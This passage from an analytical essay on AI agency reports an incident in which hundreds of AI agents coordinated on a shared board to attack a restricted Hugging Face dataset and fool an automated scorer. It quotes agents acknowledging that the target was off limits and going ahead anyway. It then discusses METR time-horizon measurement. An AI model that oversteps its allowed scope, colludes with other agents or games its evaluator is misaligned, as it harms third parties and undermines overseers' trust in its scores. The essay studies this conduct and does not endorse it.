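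The agents on the board also resembled one of Flint's optimising systems, because their joint work often continued after they lost a member. The agent that started the board handed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. When another agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file.

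This robustness had limits. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. They included all eleven agents that an AI analysis had classified as the attack's most important coordinators. The attack then lost momentum, though this may also have been partly because the agents had found little useful information about the scorer.

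### Whose goal it was

Wijk and colleagues' data on motives suggest that Levine's account, in which another AI agent supplied the goal of the attack, is only part of the explanation. They had AI agents label the motives that 100 attackers from the busiest hour of joining gave in their written reasoning. An attacker could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 referred to a direct assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The team did not have time to check the labels in detail.

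Levine seems to be right about the target. The agent that started the board had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others whether anyone had access, which led to the attack. But most of the agents apparently joined because they thought it would help them pass a test that people had given them. OpenAI had told them to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." So OpenAI gave the agents the aim of passing, other agents gave them the target, and their training had left them willing to ignore a restriction they understood.

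One can test where a model's goal comes from by changing one thing at a time, such as the prompt. If the model then drops the goal, the goal came from the prompt. If it keeps the goal under many different prompts, the goal more likely came from the weights. The incident offers a rough version of this test. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them, so the weights alone did not produce this behaviour in every situation. But many of the others may never have found the board. Of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. One researcher said training had taught the models to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may help explain this.

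It is also unclear whether to attribute goals to each agent or to the group. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early to gather information for the others, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would fail it anyway, so the sacrifice is consistent with either a goal of passing its own test or a goal of helping the group. A goal of helping the group better predicts that other agents would share useful discoveries when they expected no benefit, as they did. But agents also ignored one another's instructions to wait, and some came into conflict, so treating the whole group as a single agent would lead to mistakes too.

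### What the other concepts add

If we start from the use of world knowledge, we notice the agents' false belief about the scorer. Like Levine's pizza drone, they acted competently on an inaccurate picture of the world. An accurate picture would have removed the main reason for the attack, but they would still have cheated, because they could have submitted the improperly obtained strings.

A test of one agent's intelligence would probably have underestimated what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. The test also wouldn't have predicted that the agents would use their abilities against Hugging Face.

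The incident is also a difficult case for Drexler's approach. Each agent had a limited task, a budget and a separate workspace, which resembles the bounded services he recommends. But the separation failed, and the agents cooperated to deceive their scorer. They set up this cooperation themselves, within hours of finding the board.

A safety team that watched only for attempts to deceive people might have seen little cause for alarm. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the full report, says that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This finding needs some caution, because the researchers found that their AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and may have judged it too charitably.

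### Measuring how long a task a model can finish

The time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds about half the time, doesn't depend on a definition of goals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, however long the AI takes. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs each model on the tasks, and fits a curve predicting the model's chance of success from the human time. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

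METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the tasks it was using in May 2026, so Levine's figure of about 16 hours is at the limit of what METR could reliably measure. A more dependable estimate is about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took this estimate from METR's data in October. The estimate's 95% confidence interval still runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The same model's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to these two points gives a success rate of about two-thirds on four-hour tasks.

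The choice of tasks and the way of timing people affect these values. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time was more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

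Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

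Another limitation is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on the horizon greatly overestimate the length of real research task an AI can complete. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The study reported rapid improvement, but models were weaker where the work required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful.

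The time horizon still tracks several parts of agency. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This takes planning, coherence and flexibility, three of the abilities on Ngo's list. But METR supplies the goal with each task and decides what counts as reaching it. It also checks for runs that exploited the scoring and corrects their scores, so an agent that spent four days trying to fool a scorer might plan and adapt more than one that solved the task honestly, and still get no credit. When two models with the same 12-hour horizon are given a task they can't complete, one might report that it is impossible while the other looks for a way to cheat.
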